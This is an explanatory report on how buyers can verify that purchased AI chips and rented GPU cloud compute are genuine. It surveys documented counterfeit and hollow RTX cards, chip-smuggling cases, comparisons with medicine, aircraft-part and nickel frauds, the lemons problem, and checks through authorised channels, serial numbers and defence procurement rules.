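# Verifying the Authenticity of Purchased AI Chips and Cloud Compute

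## What a buyer of AI chips or cloud compute is promised, and how the promise can be false

AI companies do most of their computing on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that AI companies use. A company can buy accelerators or rent time on a cloud provider's machines. Either way, it sees little of what it pays for, because a purchased chip sits beneath a heat sink inside a closed server and a rented one may be on another continent.

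Verifying authenticity means checking that the buyer received what the seller described. Buyers can trace a part's paperwork, open the part up, test a cryptographic key inside the chip, measure how fast it runs, or withhold payment until it passes an agreed test. Which of these methods is useful depends on what the seller promised and how that promise might be false.

### The goods

The smallest thing for sale is the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. A factory mounts it on a small carrier, the substrate, to form a package, then solders the package to a circuit board along with the parts that regulate its power. A consumer graphics card is such a board with a cooler on top. Its memory chips sit on the board around the die, and a skilled technician can unsolder them one by one. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators (from oldest to newest, the A100, H100, H200 and B200) instead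 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the die in the same package. Some come as cards that fit a standard PCIe expansion slot. Others come as modules, in a format Nvidia calls SXM, which bolt onto a shared baseboard, commonly eight to a board.

Large buyers tend to order whole servers. Tom's Hardware reported that Sharetronic, a Chinese data-centre supplier, sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen in May and June 2025 for about $92 million, or roughly $300,000 a server. The Super Micro model holds eight H100 or H200 GPUs. A cluster is a group of these servers joined by a fast network, with shared storage and software that divides the work among them. The buyer can be cheated at any level, from the chip to the cluster. For example, a genuine die may have fake memory chips around it, or a genuine server may contain six GPUs when the contract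 specifies eight.

Some cloud providers only rent out GPUs. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, call them neoclouds and put Microsoft's spending with them at about $200 million a month, even though Microsoft runs its own data centres. The customer, or tenant, can rent a whole machine ("bare metal") and control everything on it down to the operating system. More often the tenant rents a virtual machine, whose operating system runs on top of the provider's own software, the hypervisor. The hypervisor controls which hardware the operating system can detect, so the tenant has to trust the provider for facts that an owner could check directly. A provider can also rent out part of a GPU, either by dividing its memory and computing units among several tenants or by having them take turns using it.

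The last form of rental is a reservation, in which the customer contracts for a number of GPUs from a set date for a set period. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists contract terms from one month to three years. A customer who signs for future capacity may have nothing to test yet. The rating's companion site, *GPU Cloud Reviews*, puts 26 of 85 providers in a class of services that the raters "cannot verify yet". This does not imply wrongdoing, since some of the 26 had sold out and some serve only governments. According to *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, others had not launched, despite what their marketing material implied.

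### What "as represented" covers

Sellers promise to supply goods "as represented". For accelerators, this phrase covers at least eight claims, and proving one seldom proves another.

| Claim | In a purchase | In a rental |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Die, memory and board are of the type on the invoice | The tenant's work runs on the listed type of accelerator |
| Quantity | Every unit on the packing list is present and complete | All the contracted GPUs exist and run at the same time |
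| Condition | The part is new, or as worn as the seller admits | Matters to the tenant through faults and downtime |
| Firmware (the low-level software on the chip or board) | The manufacturer's own, unaltered | The same, on a machine that earlier tenants have used |
| Right to sell | The seller owns the goods and may lawfully sell them to this buyer | The provider may lawfully serve this customer |
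| Performance | The part reaches its rated speed | GPUs, network and storage together sustain the agreed speed and uptime |
| Exclusive use | Comes with possession | No one else shares the hardware, unless the contract allows it |
| Location | Matters mainly for export law | The machine stands in the agreed country or building |

A worn chip sold as new will pass most identity tests because it is the model its markings indicate, so this kind of fraud can be profitable. PC Gamer's *Million dollar GPU counterfeiting ring busted by Chinese police* describes a ring whose victims paid full price for GPUs that were listed as new but worth a fraction of that price. Police arrested 22 people, seven of whom face criminal charges, and valued the cards at over $2 million.

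Whether a seller has the right to sell a chip has even less to do with the chip itself. The US Department of Justice alleges that one group of exporters falsified shipping papers to hide the destination of a consignment of H100s and H200s. In another indictment, it describes the export of 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025 without the licence that US law requires. Prosecutors treat the chips in both cases as real Nvidia products. In a third case, covered in TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers while the real ones were already on their way to China. An end buyer in such a chain may get exactly the chip he paid for and still be worse off than he thinks, because Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products, according to a company spokesman quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities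 take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.

Renters have grounds to complain about performance more often than about any other claim, and usually no forgery is involved. Nanos and colleagues timed the installation of PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI, on machines from many providers. The best took about 3.2 seconds, the median was 8.5, and one provider that they still recommend took 41.2. They treat slow results on small tests like this as a sign of deeper trouble with networks and storage. They consider 99.9% uptime, which allows just under nine hours of failure a year, a reasonable promise for a single server, and they mark down providers that bill customers for servers while they are broken. They admit that their method may give raters a better experience than customers get. They sent providers the criteria in August 2025, and some then installed Slurm, a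 common program for scheduling work on clusters, for the first time about a week before handing over a cluster for rating.

An owner has the machine in the building, so exclusive use and location are rarely in question. A tenant normally learns about both, and about the GPU model, from the provider or from software that the provider controls. On some open rental networks, people have listed GPUs that did not exist.

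### Frauds on record

Most well-documented counterfeits are consumer cards, especially Nvidia's RTX 4090 and its successor, the RTX 5090. Both are useful for AI work as well as games, which keeps their prices high.

One method is to sell a lesser die under a better name. In 2025 a Chinese repairer received four supposed RTX 4090s from a customer who had paid 10,000 yuan ($1,394) for each. Only one was real. The other three contained RTX 3080 and 3090 dies, from the previous generation, with new laser-engraved markings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician*, he recognised the fakes by a QR code that is in the very corner of the substrate on a real 4090 but slightly higher on the older cards. Forgers rarely move it. The substitution works because the two generations have such similar dies and memory layouts. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090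 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes a similar card, taken apart by the shop NorthWest Repair, that also had forged memory chips. TweakTown's *Watch out for fake GPUs more than ever* describes a "broken" RTX 4080, priced at about $140, in which a repairer known as Brother Zhang found the die of a laptop RTX 3060.

Other forgers use no working die at all. In June 2026 Zhang himself paid 1,500 yuan (about $221) for a second-hand RTX 4090 whose die turned out to be plastic. It bore the correct part number, AD102-300-A1, but TechSpot reported that the typeface was wrong, the QR code was missing, and the date code implied that the chip dated from 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* notes that the card was sold as broken, so a buyer would not have been surprised that it didn't work. Later that year a Russian repairer, VIK-off, examined a far better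 fake, a bare RTX 4090 board for which his customer had paid 30,000 rubles (about $350). The forger had attached the dummy die with a grid of tiny solder balls, as a factory would. According to Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project*, VIK-off noticed discrepancies in the substrate's colour, the way its surface reflected light and some of the lettering. He found what looked like GDDR6 memory, instead of the faster GDDR6X in a real 4090, only after he lifted a memory chip.

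A hollow card is the opposite case, a genuine board and cooler from which someone has removed the die and memory. Tom's Hardware's *Seller gets scammed as eBay customer returns $4,000 RTX 5090* cites reports that workshops in China move RTX 5090 dies and memory onto compact cards for AI servers. The leftover shell still looks like a graphics card from outside. Selling it as a complete card is a crime, but removing the parts is not always one. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent Chinese repair shops openly salvaging silicon from dead boards.

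Two German buyers were sold hollow cards in a case that came to light in September 2026. One paid €1,800 for a Palit RTX 5090 that costs about €4,999 new, and the other paid €2,250. Tom's Hardware reports that the first buyer had insisted on meeting the seller in person but had no computer with him to test the card. Both sellers supported their stories with a plausible invoice, and Dexter (2026), in *Снаружи — RTX 5090, внутри — пустота*, attributes the two sales to the same man. The serial numbers would have been a warning, since one didn't match the number on the box and the other had been scratched off. In 2025 another buyer paid about $2,000 for a hollow Zotac RTX 5090 whose only visible oddity was a stripped screw, according to Tom's Hardware. A customer in France received a hollow MSI card that Amazon itself had sold and shipped. Wccftech's *User Receives MSI RTX 5090 With GPU And VRAM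 Chips Torn Off* mentions a missing seal over one screw and a connector dull from use.

Such a card most likely gets into a large retailer's stock through a swapped return, though this is usually inferred. Someone buys the real card and returns something else in the box, which the retailer then sells again. In January 2026 a buyer opened an Asus RTX 5080, listed at about $1,400, and found peeling stickers and one 8-pin power socket instead of a 16-pin one. The card was probably an RTX 5060 Ti, worth about $480. Thubron, in *Nvidia RTX 5080 Amazon scam sees RTX 5060 Ti passed off*, says the order went to Asus's own store on Amazon, while Law (2026), in *Amazon Buyer Pays For RTX 5080, Gets RTX 5060 Ti Instead*, understood that the card was not sold as mint. If Thubron is right, buying from the maker's own store did not protect the customer. Sellers can also lose money through returns. In the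 eBay case reported by Tom's Hardware, a man tested a $4,000 RTX 5090, sold it, and got it back without its die and memory.

Some sellers never send the goods. A buyer in India paid about $3,000 for an RTX 5090 and received a packet of laundry detergent. The shipping label listed the weight as 1.56 kg, about half that of the card, yet Amazon refused a refund after an eight-day review, according to TweakTown's *Someone bought a GeForce RTX 5090 on Amazon*. TechSpot's *Amazon seller sends $1,400 RTX 5080 customer a cheap "gift"* (2026) describes a customer who received a trinket and a false assurance that the card was still to come. In Khabarovsk, a man transferred 310,000 rubles for a small computer meant for AI work, which he expected to receive by mid-July 2026. The computer never came, and the seller stopped answering the phone. Mail.ru's *Хабаровчанин перевел 310 тысяч за ИИ-компьютер,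 а интернет-магазин исчез* reports that the police have opened a criminal case.

The forgers in these cases put nearly all their effort into appearance rather than function. A hollow card or a plastic die does nothing when switched on, and Windows would have correctly identified the RTX 5060 Ti once it was installed. The frauds succeeded because the buyer paid before testing the card, or bought it as broken and so gave up the one test that would have exposed the fraud.

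### The missing data-centre cases

No confirmed counterfeit of an A100, H100, H200 or B200 seems to have appeared in English-language reports as of October 2026, nor any public case of a company that paid for data-centre GPUs and received none. The nearest thing is a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *GPU authenticity*. A buyer of two second-hand H100 PCIe cards found that they reported the device code 0x2330, which belongs to the SXM version, instead of the 0x2331 documented for the PCIe card. Each also had a warranty sticker that he did not remember from other H100s. Someone replied that Nvidia's attestation software, which checks a signed statement from the chip, could show that the die was a real H100. But the check would also succeed if someone had taken the die from an SXM module and got it working on a PCIe card. Nobody in the thread established what the cards were.

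The lack of public reports of fake data-centre chips is only weak evidence that they are rare. Fewer fakes might be expected there than among consumer products, because data-centre operators run their servers hard soon after delivery, and a forger cannot simply solder cheap memory around a die when the memory is in the same package. But the consumer cases are public mostly because repairers make videos of them or angry customers post photographs. A company that has lost millions has less reason to publish, and the buyer of a smuggled H100 can hardly take it to Nvidia. Several consumer cases were also first reported in Chinese, and data-centre cases may have been too, without reaching the English-language press. The consumer cases don't give a rate of fraud either, since nobody has counted the honest sales.

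### Error and ordinary variation

A part is counterfeit only if someone has deliberately misstated its identity, origin or condition, but sellers can also mislead buyers by mistake. A TechPowerUp forum thread, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 FE Buyer Receives Mislabeled Card*, describes an RTX 5080 Founders Edition, Nvidia's own-brand version, engraved with "5090". This looks more like a factory error than fraud. A retailer who ships a swapped return may likewise have described it falsely but in good faith. Nanos and colleagues found cloud providers that had mistakenly left off a setting that lets GPUs in different servers exchange data directly. The tenant gets a slow cluster, much as if the provider had supplied lesser hardware, and cannot distinguish the two cases with a speed test alone.

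Even when nothing is wrong, two chips of the same model differ slightly in speed and power draw. A GPU a few per cent slower than another of the same model may be genuine, so a buyer who wants to reject slow chips has to agree on a minimum speed with the seller beforehand.

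## How the AI chip supply chain differs from those of other goods

Very few companies can make an accelerator, so a forger who wants a working fake has to start from a part that one of them made. Pills, engine parts and metal don't have this protection, because many people can produce something that looks right. But those trades have safeguards that the chip trade lacks, such as laws on who may resell the goods and inspectors whose certificates every buyer accepts.

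### From designer to tenant

Nvidia and its main competitors design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored chart, puts Nvidia at about 65.5% of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. The chart measures computing power by converting each chip's peak speed into a number of H100s. The shares are estimates, since most designers do not publish exact sales, according to *Methodology*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to its own sales data.

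A foundry, or contract manufacturer, makes the dies. Counterpoint Research puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of foundry revenue for all kinds of chips at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% of a broader market that includes companies that manufacture their own designs. TSMC has few rivals under either definition in the most advanced manufacturing, which Nvidia and AMD use.

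Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The order may change again, since TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that Samsung was first to get the newest generation, HBM4, through validation.

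Packaging joins the die and the memory. In TSMC's CoWoS process, a factory places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far finer wiring than a circuit board, then mounts the assembly on the substrate. A repair shop has no practical way to repeat this step. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target for CoWoS to 125,000 wafers a month.

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build boards and servers, many of which are sold under the Dell, Super Micro, Hewlett Packard Enterprise or Lenovo name. This stage involves more firms than any earlier one, and distributors and resellers add to the number. Prices are already high here. The Wire China describes an October 2024 order in which Lenovo sold 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million, or $180,000 a board. That is $22,500 a GPU if each board held eight.

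Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated among a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies of that size can deal directly with chip designers, so brokers and second-hand dealers mostly serve the owners of the remaining 29%. Many of the best-known AI companies rent their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had probably fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million that the industry had sold by then.

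Google and Amazon have mostly kept the chips they design and rented them out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its data on chip owners therefore counts every Google TPU as Google's, though it notes that Broadcom plans to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic. Customers who rent a TPU from Google have little reason to fear a counterfeit, but nearly everything they know about the machine comes from Google, which also designed it.

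### What helps a buyer who wants to check

Every genuine H100 has a die that Nvidia designed and TSMC made, so a buyer who doubts a chip knows which companies to ask. Accelerators also sell in the millions, which is few enough for a maker to keep a record of each unit. By comparison, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) cites an official estimate that the world buys nearly 1 trillion chips of all kinds a year, most of them cheap parts for products such as cars and appliances.

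AI accelerators are expensive enough to justify checks that would be uneconomical for cheap parts. An hour of a technician's time might cost $100, less than 0.5% of the price of a $22,500 accelerator. The buyer of a $2 chip can afford to test only a small sample.

Recent data-centre GPUs also contain a secret key, which lets a chip prove its identity to someone who has never seen it (attestation). A pill or a sheet of nickel cannot contain anything similar. The manufacturer can put a code on the package, but that code identifies only the package, not the product inside.

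Finally, buyers can test the performance they are paying for. An AI chip multiplies large tables of numbers at a known rate and has a known amount of memory, and a program can measure both within minutes. A forger can change the name that a lesser chip displays but can't make it calculate faster than its circuits allow. Patients can't test a pill this way, and an airline wouldn't install a suspect engine part to see whether it fails.

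### What gets in the way

Buyers often lack the leverage to insist on tests. Counterpoint Research found in the third quarter of 2026 that AI-related demand for advanced chips and packaging was still growing faster than supply. When goods are scarce, makers ration them among their customers, a practice known as allocation. A customer with a small allocation may turn to a broker, who can sell to another buyer if the customer wants a week to test the chips first. Ordinary components have the same problem. CALCE's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park*, a meeting of specialists in counterfeit electronics, included a panel on the return of allocation and long lead times.

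Scarcity also makes parts of a server worth stealing. The market for DRAM, the ordinary memory in servers alongside the GPUs, was 385% larger in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. DRAM comes in modules that anyone can pull out by hand, and a buyer who tests only the GPUs could miss that half the memory modules are gone.

US export controls add to the scarcity by barring some buyers from the authorised channel. Greg Thomas, whose firm monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that the profits are "just too good" for smugglers to resist. Grey-market chips are usually genuine, but their labels and papers may be false. In one case that The Wire China describes, workers allegedly covered Nvidia's name with stickers that read "SANDKYAN", a meaningless brand. An inspector who relied on labels would have rejected real Nvidia hardware. The buyer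 of a smuggled chip also can't easily ask Nvidia about it.

An AI chip depends on its maker long after the sale because it needs firmware and drivers that the maker signs and periodically fixes. If the maker refuses to support an owner, that owner may be left with known faults. The same software reports the chip's model name, serial number and memory size to the person testing it, so these details may be false if someone has altered the software.

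AI chips also lose value quickly. Nvidia went from the A100 to the B200 in less than five years, and each new generation lowers the price of the older ones. A buyer who stores servers for six months before testing them loses money, as does one who spends three years suing the seller, even if the suit succeeds. Heat and repeated temperature changes also age the chip and its solder joints, with little visible damage. A GPU that has run at full load for three years may look new after cleaning, and it may run as fast as a new one until it fails.

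A cloud tenant has most of these problems too, and can't open the case, read a label or bring in an inspector unless the provider agrees.

### Medicines, aircraft parts and nickel

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires most packages of prescription medicine to carry a unique serial number, in a barcode that also contains the product code, batch and expiry date. Only licensed or authorised firms may trade in the medicine. They must pass on electronic records with each sale, and they can ask the manufacturer whether it issued a given number.

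The law had been in force for several years when the drug company Gilead said, in January 2022, that distributors outside its authorised network had sold 85,247 bottles of counterfeit HIV medicine over two years. Gilead valued them at more than $250 million. Many were real Gilead bottles that someone had refilled with other tablets and resealed, with forged papers showing that they came from legitimate suppliers. A real bottle can carry a real serial number, so looking up the number does not prove what the bottle contains. The hollow RTX 5090s were the same kind of fraud, carried out with graphics cards instead of bottles.

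Chips can easily be given serial numbers, as medicines are, and server makers already use them. A secret key in the die is better because it stays with the die if the die is removed from the card. However, the legal duty to record every change of owner of a medicine does not extend to chips. Nobody needs a licence to resell a GPU, and unlike a pill, a chip may pass through several owners over many years of use.

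Aircraft parts have a different safeguard, the Authorised Release Certificate, in which an approved company certifies that a part is fit to fly. Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala forged these certificates on his home computer in Surrey. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, his company, AOG Technics, sold over 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates between January 2019 and July 2023. He also invented employees to sign emails. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* reports that some certificates described parts as new or overhauled when they were neither.

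The parts were worth £6.9 million, or about £115 each, but the fraud cost airlines and manufacturers over £39.3 million because airlines had to ground planes. The fraud lasted four and a half years and ended when one airline asked Safran, the supposed source of a part, whether the part's certificate was real. The certificate was fake, and regulators soon extended their warnings to everything AOG had sold.

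Chip buyers should likewise check with the manufacturer. Checking costs almost nothing, and its effectiveness doesn't depend on how good the forgery is. Chips have no equivalent of the certificate itself, however. Aviation regulators approve the companies that overhaul parts, and airlines keep records of how long critical parts have been in use. No regulator approves the companies that refurbish accelerators, so a seller who describes a used GPU as "refurbished" may have replaced its cooling system and tested it for a week, or may only have cleaned it.

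Metal has no serial number and no maker who can recognise it, so traders rely on documents and inspection. In 2021 and 2022 the commodity trader Trafigura paid companies linked to the businessman Prateek Gupta about $500 million for 107 cargoes, nearly all sold as high-grade nickel. According to the judgment in *Trafigura v Gupta* (Saini, 2026), Trafigura still held 91 of them when it discovered the fraud, and it resold almost all of these for just under $10 million, about 2% of what it had paid. The bills of lading (the carrier's receipts, which also give title to the goods) listed nickel, but the cargoes contained cheap metals such as stainless steel, or worthless material.

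Trafigura had the right to open the containers, but for a long time it had little reason to. It was in effect financing the cargoes while they were at sea, and it expected the sellers to buy them back. Its head of nickel trading testified that the company did not inspect the cargoes because it relied on the contract. In October 2022, Citi, the bank behind the financing, asked for inspections. The sellers stalled for nearly two weeks. They offered two cargoes for inspection by a firm they chose, which the Indian authorities had penalised for false certificates. When Trafigura insisted on its own inspectors, the sellers objected. Saini concluded that they had planned to obtain a false report. Trafigura's inspectors opened a sample of containers in Rotterdam on 9 November and found what looked like carbon steel.

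Gupta argued that Trafigura knew about the scheme and had proposed it itself, but Saini rejected this defence. In the criminal case in Dubai, a court convicted Gupta of forgery in 2024, but he was acquitted on appeal, according to *Gupta was convicted, then acquitted, in Dubai over Trafigura fraud* (Atkins, 2026).

Independent inspection also works for chips, provided that the buyer chooses the inspector. It is quicker for chips than for nickel, since Trafigura needed one to two weeks to remove, open and reseal a container. The risk is similar too, because a lender that accepts sealed servers as security for a loan, or a dealer who resells them unopened, has as little reason to look inside as Trafigura had. But chips lack a fixed standard like the one for nickel, which in these contracts had to be at least 99.8% pure and of an approved brand. A laboratory can determine whether nickel meets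 that standard, and any tonne that does is as good as another. Two H100s with the same part number may have been used very differently, so testing one reveals little about the other's wear.

### Ordinary electronic components

The closest comparison is with cheaper chips, for which better records exist. ERAI, a US company that collects reports of suspect parts, received 748 reports in 2025 (Akhoundov, *2025 Annual Report*), 29.1% fewer than the 1,055 it received in 2024 (Akhoundov, *2024 Annual Report*). The 2024 total included a single batch of 248 parts that the US government submitted in May, and without that batch the drop is only 7.4%. About 69% of the 2025 reports concerned suspected counterfeits, and the rest concerned parts that failed to meet their specification for other or unknown reasons.

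Global chip sales rose by about 26% in the same year, and reports had previously tended to rise and fall with sales. Akhoundov suggests that much of the growth came from AI components, which are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and legally controlled. This may be right, but it can't be confirmed from these figures, because independent distributors and test laboratories submit about 80% of the reports, and the large cloud companies, which buy most accelerators, do not appear as a group. Super Micro, which builds AI servers, was among the brands that ERAI recorded for the first time in 2025. This is a small warning sign, but the report does not describe the part or what was wrong with it.

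About 60% of the reported counterfeit parts were obsolete, and no authorised seller stocks obsolete parts. But 36% were still in production, so buyers of current accelerators may also be at risk.

Of the suspected counterfeits, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, while the other reports gave no result. Two in three parts with a known result therefore passed, but these figures don't give a true pass rate. The 24% is too low because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports, and the 12% misses some failures because ERAI does not class a part as a suspected counterfeit merely for failing an electrical test. The result still makes sense, because a used chip with new markings is electrically the right chip, just as a used accelerator in a new box would be.

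### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad used cars) describes what happens to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The argument applies equally well to used accelerators. Suppose equal numbers of three kinds are for sale, all of the same model and equally fast today. The prices below are invented.

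| Remaining life | Worth to a buyer | Least the seller will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Long | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Medium | $14,000 | $12,000 |
| Short | $6,000 | $4,000 |

If buyers could tell the three apart, every chip would sell, and each sale would leave buyer and seller $2,000 better off between them. But they can't, so a sensible buyer offers no more than the average value, $13,333. Owners of long-lived chips want at least $18,000, so they withdraw. Buyers realise this and lower their offers to the average value of the remaining chips, $10,000. That is too little for the owners of medium chips, who also withdraw. Only the worst chips are left, at no more than $6,000. All this happens without anyone lying. Akerlof added that dishonest sellers do harm beyond the money they take, because they drive honest sellers out of business.

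Buyers of accelerators are better off than this in one way, since they can check the model, memory and speed before they pay. Fake or lesser chips therefore need not lower the price of real ones, as long as buyers run the tests. Remaining life is harder to check. A demanding test might make the most worn chips fail, which would remove the bottom row of the table. The other chips would then be worth $17,000 on average, still $1,000 less than the owners of the best chips will accept, so the test would restore trade in medium chips but not in the best ones.

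Whether the market unravels depends on how much owners want to keep their chips. A data centre that needs the space and electricity for a newer model may be willing to sell a good H100 for $13,000. If only that is changed in the table, all three kinds sell at the original average of $13,333. Rapid turnover hurts buyers in other ways, but it may keep good chips on the second-hand market because their owners are selling for reasons unrelated to wear.

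Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A one-year guarantee costs a seller little if the chips are durable and a lot if they are worn, so a seller's willingness to offer one is evidence that the chips are durable. But a guarantee is useful only if the seller is able and willing to pay, and a grey-market dealer may have disappeared by the time the chip fails.

A customer who rents compute by the hour has little need for a guarantee, since they can leave if the machine performs poorly and lose only what they have paid so far. A customer who has reserved a cluster for three years and paid in advance is more like someone who has bought a used car.

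## Buying through authorised channels and checking provenance records

Manufacturers usually guarantee only chips bought through the authorised channel, which consists of the manufacturer itself and the distributors, server makers and cloud partners it has approved to sell its products. An authorised sale also leaves records that the buyer or a later one can check.

### How an authorised sale works

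Nvidia sells most of its data-centre accelerators to server makers and a few very large customers. In a shortage, each server maker divides its allocation among its own customers. A smaller company orders from a server maker or a distributor, which it can find in the partner lists on the manufacturers' websites.

The sellers also check the buyer. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports the requirements that prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung described in August 2026 for buying Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300, a successor to the B200. The buyer must be on Nvidia's whitelist and submit documents on who will use the servers and for what. Both companies verify the documents, and the buyer may not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must also visit the site.

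According to US prosecutors, checks like these stopped at least one large order. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a $61,788,560 purchase order for 232 servers, which three men allegedly meant to send to China through Thailand. In January 2024 the server maker, probably Super Micro, replied that it feared the servers would end up in China, partly because nobody had copied the supposed Thai buyer into the emails. Employees of the chip maker, probably Nvidia, were also suspicious, and the server maker put the order on hold and refunded the part payment. Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its due diligence works well. The case does show that the checks can work, but not how often they fail, because Nvidia can't count the smugglers it has approved by mistake.

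These checks exist to comply with export law, so they do little directly to protect a buyer from fakes. But they leave a record of which company bought which servers, and support after the sale depends on similar records. When an owner needs a repair, they quote the serial number, and the support desk looks up the model, shipping date and warranty. Some makers publish part of this information. Dell's website shows a server's model and warranty status to anyone who enters its service tag, Dell's name for the serial number. Each Nvidia H100 PCIe card came with a five-year software subscription that the owner activates with the card's serial number. If someone has already activated the subscription for a card sold as new, the card is probably not new.

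### Checking a seller and a serial number

A buyer can check a seller and its goods in five steps.

1. Find the seller in the manufacturer's own partner list. Then ask the manufacturer, using contact details from its website, whether that exact company may sell that product in that country.
2. Ask the seller for the invoice from every sale since manufacture, and call the companies that issued them.
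3. Get the serial numbers before paying. Ask the manufacturer whether it issued them, for which model, when it shipped the goods, and whether anyone has reported them stolen.
4. On delivery, compare the serial numbers on the invoice, the box and the board with the number stored in the firmware.
5. Register the warranty in the buyer's own name, or have the previous owner transfer it.

A seller's place on a partner list doesn't prove where a particular chip came from. When the US Department of Defense drafted its rules on counterfeit parts, it noted that an "authorized reseller", unlike an authorised dealer, is not required to obtain its parts from the original manufacturer. Buyers should therefore ask where the chips came from as well as checking the seller's status.

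On delivery, a buyer can use nvidia-smi, a program that comes with Nvidia's driver, to display the serial number stored in a data-centre card's firmware, which should match the one printed on the board. Consumer cards generally don't report a serial number this way, so their buyers can only compare the stickers on the box and the board. If the numbers on the box and the board differ, someone may have repacked a returned card. If the numbers on the board and in the firmware differ, someone may have moved a label or swapped a part. An honest repair can also cause either mismatch, but the repairer should have a record of it.

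Matching serial numbers are weaker evidence that a card is genuine than mismatched ones are that something is wrong. A forger can copy a number from a photograph of a real card and print it on a label, and the manufacturer will then confirm that the number is genuine. A buyer of many cards has some protection, because a forger with only a few real numbers must reuse them, and the buyer can find the duplicates with a spreadsheet. The number in the firmware is harder to fake than the one on the label, though altered software can misreport it.

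### AMD's sealed label

Manufacturers often put a security seal on retail products. AMD, for example, seals every retail box of its Ryzen and EPYC processors with a label that has a colour-shifting logo, a holographic stripe reading "VALID" and a QR code. The buyer checks that the seal is intact, tilts the label to see the colours change, scans the code, and compares the serial number on the label with the one visible on the processor through a window in the box.

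An intact seal with a matching serial number is good evidence that nobody has opened the box since AMD sealed it. The QR code alone is much weaker evidence, because a copied code scans just as well as the original unless AMD notices that the same code is being scanned in several places. A forger could also steam off a real label, replace the processor with a lesser one engraved with the same number, and reseal the box, though this is more work than most graphics card forgers have done. A seal can't show whether the seller owns the box or whether someone has dropped it.

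The method is also of little use to buyers of accelerators, which seldom come in a retail box. Even with processors, if a shop sells one without its packaging, AMD refers the buyer to the shop for warranty service and questions about authenticity.

### The order of preference in US defence contracts

The US Department of Defense buys electronics that have to work for decades, often long after production ends, so it writes rules about counterfeits into its contracts. *252.246-7008 Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023) sets out where a contractor may buy parts. An "electronic part" can be a single chip or a whole circuit assembly, so a graphics card would count.

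| Source | When the contractor may use it | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
| The original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, or suppliers that buy only from these | Whenever the part is in production or they have it in stock | Keep records that trace the part to its manufacturer |
| A supplier that the contractor has vetted | When the part is out of production and the sources above have none in stock | Vet the supplier by industry standards, take responsibility for authenticity, and accept government review |
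| Anyone else | When the sources above can't supply the part | Notify the government promptly in writing, then inspect, test and authenticate the part |

The strictest duties also apply if the contractor can't confirm that a part is new and hasn't been mixed with used or returned stock. A contractor who can't trace a part to its manufacturer must also test it.

These rules allow contractors to use vetted suppliers only for parts that are out of production. If an accelerator is still in production but sold out everywhere, a contractor who buys from a broker has to notify the government and test the part, however reputable the broker. A private buyer has no such duty but could sensibly adopt the same rule, since forgers have most to gain during shortages. The order of preference is also useful to buyers without a laboratory. Virginia Tech's *Counterfeit Parts*, a university purchasing procedure,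 adopts it because the university is not certified to test suspect parts.

A companion clause, *252.246-7007 Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), requires larger contractors to run a system for catching counterfeits. Its definition of a counterfeit includes used parts sold as new and parts with a false serial number or date code. Contractors must choose tests based on how likely a part is to be counterfeit, how likely the test is to detect it, and how much harm a counterfeit would do in a finished product. If the system is inadequate, the government may withhold payment.

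The clause also forbids contractors from returning a suspect part to the seller until someone has shown it to be authentic. Ordinary buyers usually return suspect parts for a refund, and the seller can then offer the same fake to someone else. A buyer who wants both the refund and the evidence could agree with the seller in advance that a laboratory will hold disputed parts.

DoD leaves most of the technical detail to industry standards. The best known come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and each is for a different kind of company.

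- AS5553 is for companies that buy parts and build them into products. They need a written plan for controlling counterfeits, which covers training, the choice of suppliers, contract terms, checks on incoming parts, quarantine and reporting.
- AS6496 is for authorised distributors. They have to obtain parts from the manufacturer and keep records that trace them back to it. Before they restock a returned part, they have to check that it is the one they sold.
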